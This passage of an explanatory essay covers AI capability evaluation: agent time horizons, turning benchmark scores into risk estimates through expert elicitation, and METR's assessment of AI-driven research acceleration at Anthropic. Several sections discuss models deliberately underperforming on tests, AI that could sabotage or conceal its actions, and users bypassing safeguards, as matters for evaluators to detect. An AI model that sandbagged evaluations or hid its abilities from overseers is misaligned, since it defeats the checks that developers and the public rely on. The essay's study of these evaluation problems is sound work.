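Failures unrelated to a task's length can keep the 80% horizon short. If 15% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 85%, and an agent would need to complete 94% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted for this problem and found that his overall conclusions changed little, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

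Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how the benchmark horizon was estimated. Naam's longest measured 80% horizon is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The longer figures rely on a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap at OpenAI would be 15-fold if it were calculated from the measured four hours. Newer models are more capable than Mythos Preview, so the right figure is probably between 15 and 33.

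The workers' familiarity with the job could explain much of the remaining gap. METR's human times come mostly from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced staff, a task it counts as 16 minutes might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam acknowledges that familiarity could account for up to a tenfold difference, which would leave a gap of about three to four times. But OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies.

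The definitions of success differ too. METR's maintainers accepted about half of the changes that had passed automatic tests. Suppose a stricter standard cuts an AI's success rate from 80% to 40% on tasks of a given length. With b = 0.6, as in the earlier example, tasks would have to be about eight times shorter before the AI succeeded 80% of the time again. Combined with a fivefold difference in familiarity, this would shorten the horizon 40-fold, which is enough to account for nearly all of the gap at both companies.

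That calculation shows only that both sets of figures could be right. OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer, and some of the company's tasks may be harder for AI for reasons other than familiarity or scoring. Naam says that the benchmark charts may be "narrowly correct" about the tasks they measure. His stronger claim, that they mislead people about AI research inside companies, is well supported even if the exact ratios are not. OpenAI's success rates are the right starting point for estimating how soon AI could replace its researchers, but they would be a poor guide to a hacker's prospects on an unfamiliar network.

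A short horizon on company work also doesn't mean AI contributes little to it. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. A researcher can start several attempts and keep the one that works, if checking them is quick. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said a team would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents for three months. Such opinions can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial with developers showed.

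METR's study of Anthropic is consistent with the survey. According to Naam, METR estimated that the company's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

A company could test Naam's argument by giving the same sample of its tasks to its own staff, outside contractors and agents. Automatic tests would score the work, and so would reviewers who did not know who had done it. Comparing staff with contractors would show the effect of familiarity, and comparing the reviewers' scores with the automatic ones would show the effect of the scoring method. Any remaining gap between the agents' results on these tasks and on benchmark tasks of the same length would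 have to come from the tasks themselves.

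## How does a measured difference become a judgement about risk?

When an AI outscores virologists on a written test, an evaluator has to go beyond the score to judge the risk that someone will be harmed with the AI's help. The evaluator has to infer what the AI can do in general, which step of a harmful plan that ability would make easier, how often the plan would then succeed, and how much damage it would do.

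### From a score to expected damage

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out these inferences for one kind of crime, in which a criminal group sends targeted emails to a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The six parts of their model are the number of groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting in, the chance of deploying working malware, the chance of achieving the group's aims, and the damage from a successful attack.

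Suppose ten groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. They get in 20% of the time, their malware then works 25% of the time, and they achieve their aims in 40% of the remaining cases. That gives 200 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 4 successful attacks a year. At $5 million each, the expected annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the malware success rate from 25% to 50% and the other figures stay the same, the expected damage doubles to $40 million.

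A programming benchmark can help estimate only the malware figure. If AI also made the crime easy enough for thirty groups to try it instead of ten, the expected damage would be $120 million. No comparison of AI and human programmers would have shown that increase in the number of groups.

Each inference depends on assumptions that the score itself cannot confirm:

| Inference | What the evaluator assumes |
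|---|---|
| From the score to a capability | The AI did not cheat or already know the answers, and the test came close to its best performance |
| From the capability to a step in the plan | The test tasks require the same skills as the real step |
| From the step to the whole plan | Attackers can get the AI and use it well, and no other step stops them |
| From the plan to likelihood and severity | The estimates of how many people would try, how defenders would respond and how much damage would follow are roughly right |

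Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that an AI that scores 60% on a standard set of security questions will probably score about 60% on similar questions from the same set. But real attackers face problems from outside that set, and the AI might do much better or worse on those.

Safeguards can also lower the risk by limiting access to the AI, even if its capability stays the same. If only half of the criminal groups can get past the safeguards, the average chance that the malware works is 37.5% instead of 50%, and the ten groups carry out six successful attacks instead of eight.

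### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so researchers ask experts to estimate them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for the risks of power plants. Murray and colleagues did this for the malware step, telling cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of success without AI, an estimate from professional forecasters. The experts then looked at five hacking challenges from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours to solve. For each challenge, they estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge were the hardest its AI could solve.

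The experts met online for two hours and split into two groups. They had seven and a half minutes to study each challenge and make an estimate alone, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half to revise their estimates. They put the chance of success at 30% to 35% for an AI like the leading models of the time, such as o1, and at 40% to 65% for an AI that could solve the hardest challenges.

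The range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought competition challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas making real malware involves many connected problems. Group B also thought few people know how to use AI well for this.

On the fourth challenge, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, Group A's estimates averaged 52% before discussion and 58% after. Group B's went from 34% to 33%, so discussion within each group widened the gap between them. In the example with ten criminal groups, A's final figure would mean about nine successful attacks a year and B's about five, though both had the same information about the AI. A more precise Cybench score would not have settled their disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building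 more such challenges won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real step, such as uplift studies.

The estimates for the harder challenges come from only five people. Of the eleven experts who accepted the invitation, two could not attend, two left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts saw the challenges in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. One expert nevertheless lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% on the third challenge because they judged it more tedious than creative.

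The numbers are therefore too weak to base a decision on, but the disagreement between the groups is informative. It also matters more now, because current models can solve many hard challenges, and the groups disagreed most about those.

### What a failed test shows

An AI that breaks into a test system without cheating can break into similar systems, but an AI that fails may do so only because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart therefore describe a test result as a lower bound on what an AI can do. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts.

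How much a failure should reassure an evaluator depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a dangerous task, and her test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. After a failed test, the chance that the model can do the task is still

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

If her test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. But it is hard to know which kind of test she has. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a model's best performance.

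For misuse, though, evaluators only need to find what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could possibly do. They can have an advantage over attackers if they test a version without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if attackers can download or steal the model. When a model fails a test, the result is less reassuring if the model might act against its developers, because it could use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out.

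Extra checks can make a low score more credible. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped to show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Because OpenAI was answering questions about its own model, a checklist like this works only if the company is honest.

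### When AI passes the experts

Developers could once argue simply that a model posed little risk because it scored below experts. If a weapon can't be made without a skilled virologist, and the AI knows much less than one, then anyone who wants the weapon still has to recruit a virologist. The tests didn't need to be precise as long as the gap was wide. If virologists scored 22% and a model scored 5%, the model would still be well behind even if better prompts doubled its score.

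The argument always had a weakness, since an AI that knows less than an expert can still teach a novice something. It fails now that models score more than twice as high as virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test leaves out laboratory work, so the new scores do not prove that a novice with AI could make a weapon. But the developer has lost its main reason for thinking that a novice could not, and needs different evidence.

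Hands-on trials can provide some of that evidence if they show that people still fail in the laboratory with the best AI available. The rest has to be about safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that users can't reliably bypass the restrictions, and take precautions against theft of the model. For sabotage by AI itself, the policy allows a safety case to rely heavily at first on what the AI cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, limits on the AI's access, and evidence that the AI does not tend to deceive people.

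An evaluator has to compare the AI with experts and also assess whether its users can get past the developer's safeguards. A reliable way around them could increase the risk a great deal, whereas ten more points on a virology test would hardly affect it as long as the safeguards held.

### Which people set the threshold?

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has four capability thresholds, and three of them refer to people:

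| Danger | Human reference point | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | World-leading specialists, of whom there may be a few hundred | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
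| Automated research, starting with AI research | Anthropic's own research staff | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |

The fourth threshold, for AI systems that could commit sabotage, has no human reference point. It depends on how much people rely on the AI, what it can access, and how well it can act on its own and conceal what it does.

These thresholds call for different evidence. The threshold for known weapons depends on whether graduates succeed more often with AI, which calls for an uplift study. The threshold for new weapons depends on whether AI could replace a specialist whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline for this comparison is a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date guards against the gradual drift that STREAM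 warns of when developers compare each model only with the previous one.

The policy's threshold for research staff also requires that the AI be able to replace them at no more than five times their cost. An AI that was as good as the staff but twenty times as expensive would not meet it.

The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so it's unclear whether AI would have to raise graduates' success rate from 5% to 7% or from 5% to 25%. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details of the tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

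The reference points for AI research have also changed over time. Anthropic's (2026) version history for the policy mentions a 2024 benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, the company set separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A rewritten policy took effect two weeks later, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. There may be good reasons for this, but someone who followed only whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold would have missed how much closer AI had come to doing the work of junior staff.

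A threshold is also little use if a model can cross it between tests. Barnett and Thiergart found that the early frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI relied, openly or implicitly, on warning signs appearing well before dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, because it could not predict the margin confidently with its methods.

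### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can also meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research without replacing the staff. This happens if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If AI normally gains the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing each year, the doubled pace would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) each year.

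Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its progress had not yet doubled. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate". An outside review by METR (2026) had already found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it cited a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

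Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff numbers, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's central estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this overall judgement partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

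If we treat that interval as a rough guide to probability, there was about a 40% chance that the true pace on the index had more than doubled. This isn't strong evidence either way about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, and it seems right to put that burden on the company when the threshold is meant to prevent catastrophes.

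The cause of the speedup also matters. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation. The speedup also began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself.

Even with these figures, the policy's wording can be read in at least two ways. On a strict reading, AI has to double the pace compared with what it would have been without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. The pace with AI is only 1.6 times that, and Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet the threshold. On a looser reading, the total pace has to double and AI only has to be a large part of the reason. Ajeya Cotra of METR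 appears to have read it this way, since she wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Rodriguez describes an objection to the estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the rise in scores to a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Ord gets a pace of 1.4 instead of 1.9 after allowing for that jump. Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when its models are compared with competitors' models, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers easily verified tasks, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

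METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and almost always got a figure of around two. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that Anthropic had redacted METR's main reason for its conclusion, leaving only the test scores visible.

The redactions make this defence hard to assess. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown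 calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. A second group with access to the full report could check the reasoning, and the report would not have to be published.

### Why task comparisons could not settle the question

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's progress, but a faster worker does not speed up every part of a project. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent on programming and half on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the project takes 50/12 + 50 ≈ 54 days, so the pace rises only 1.8-fold, and even instant programming would only double it.

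This may help explain a large difference in the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But the figure could be right for individual tasks even if the company as a whole moves only about twice as fast. Anthropic's policy warns against treating doubled productivity as doubled progress.

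AI can also speed up research that it cannot do alone. One employee told METR that researchers find promising directions because they can give Claude ten ideas and see which work. Claude might do worse than a good researcher in a direct comparison and still save that researcher weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August Claude could mostly complete 26% of the measured research work from a general instruction, under human oversight, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area, so Anthropic was far from replacing its whole staff, even though its pace of progress was close to doubling.

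To find the cause of the speedup, METR needed information that task comparisons don't provide, such as how fast computing had grown, how many people Anthropic had hired, and whether a shortage of data or chips was about to slow the work. It found no major bottleneck likely to appear within 12 months, but was not confident of this because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the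 company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by covering a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

The consequences of the decision are less clear. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, attempt ambitious security projects, and publish reports for outside review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including protection against theft by leading states, but Anthropic does not commit to these if its competitors don't adopt them. Rodriguez reports that when Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

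### The case for and against human reference points

A threshold based on people is easier to understand than a benchmark score. A minister who hears that an AI scored 58% on a virology test has no obvious reason to act, but she can see why it matters if an AI can do the work of a specialist when only a few hundred such specialists exist. Comparing AI with people also shows what has been preventing harm. If new biological weapons are rare because few people can design them and hardly any of those people want to, then an AI that supplies the expertise removes much of that protection.

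The result of a comparison with humans depends on which people are chosen, so a company can make a threshold easier or harder to reach by changing a few words in its definition. A reference group such as "our entire set of Research Scientists" also changes whenever the company hires, and outsiders cannot test that group.

Human reference points can also miss abilities that no person has. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained on genetic data as well as text, which might identify biological dangers that experts have overlooked. Experts would not write a test for such an ability, and developers could not train the model to reveal it because they would have no examples to train it on. Human reference points also do not capture the danger from AI that performs worse than people but is cheap enough to use in bulk.

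Human reference points therefore work best where scarce skill is the main barrier to harm, as with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy already uses access and speed, rather than human reference points, for sabotage and the pace of AI research. In cybersecurity, evaluators can often measure the outcome directly by giving an AI a realistic, defended network to attack and recording whether it gets in, how long it takes and how much it costs. If the AI gets in, the network needs better defences, even if no human attacker would have thought of the method.
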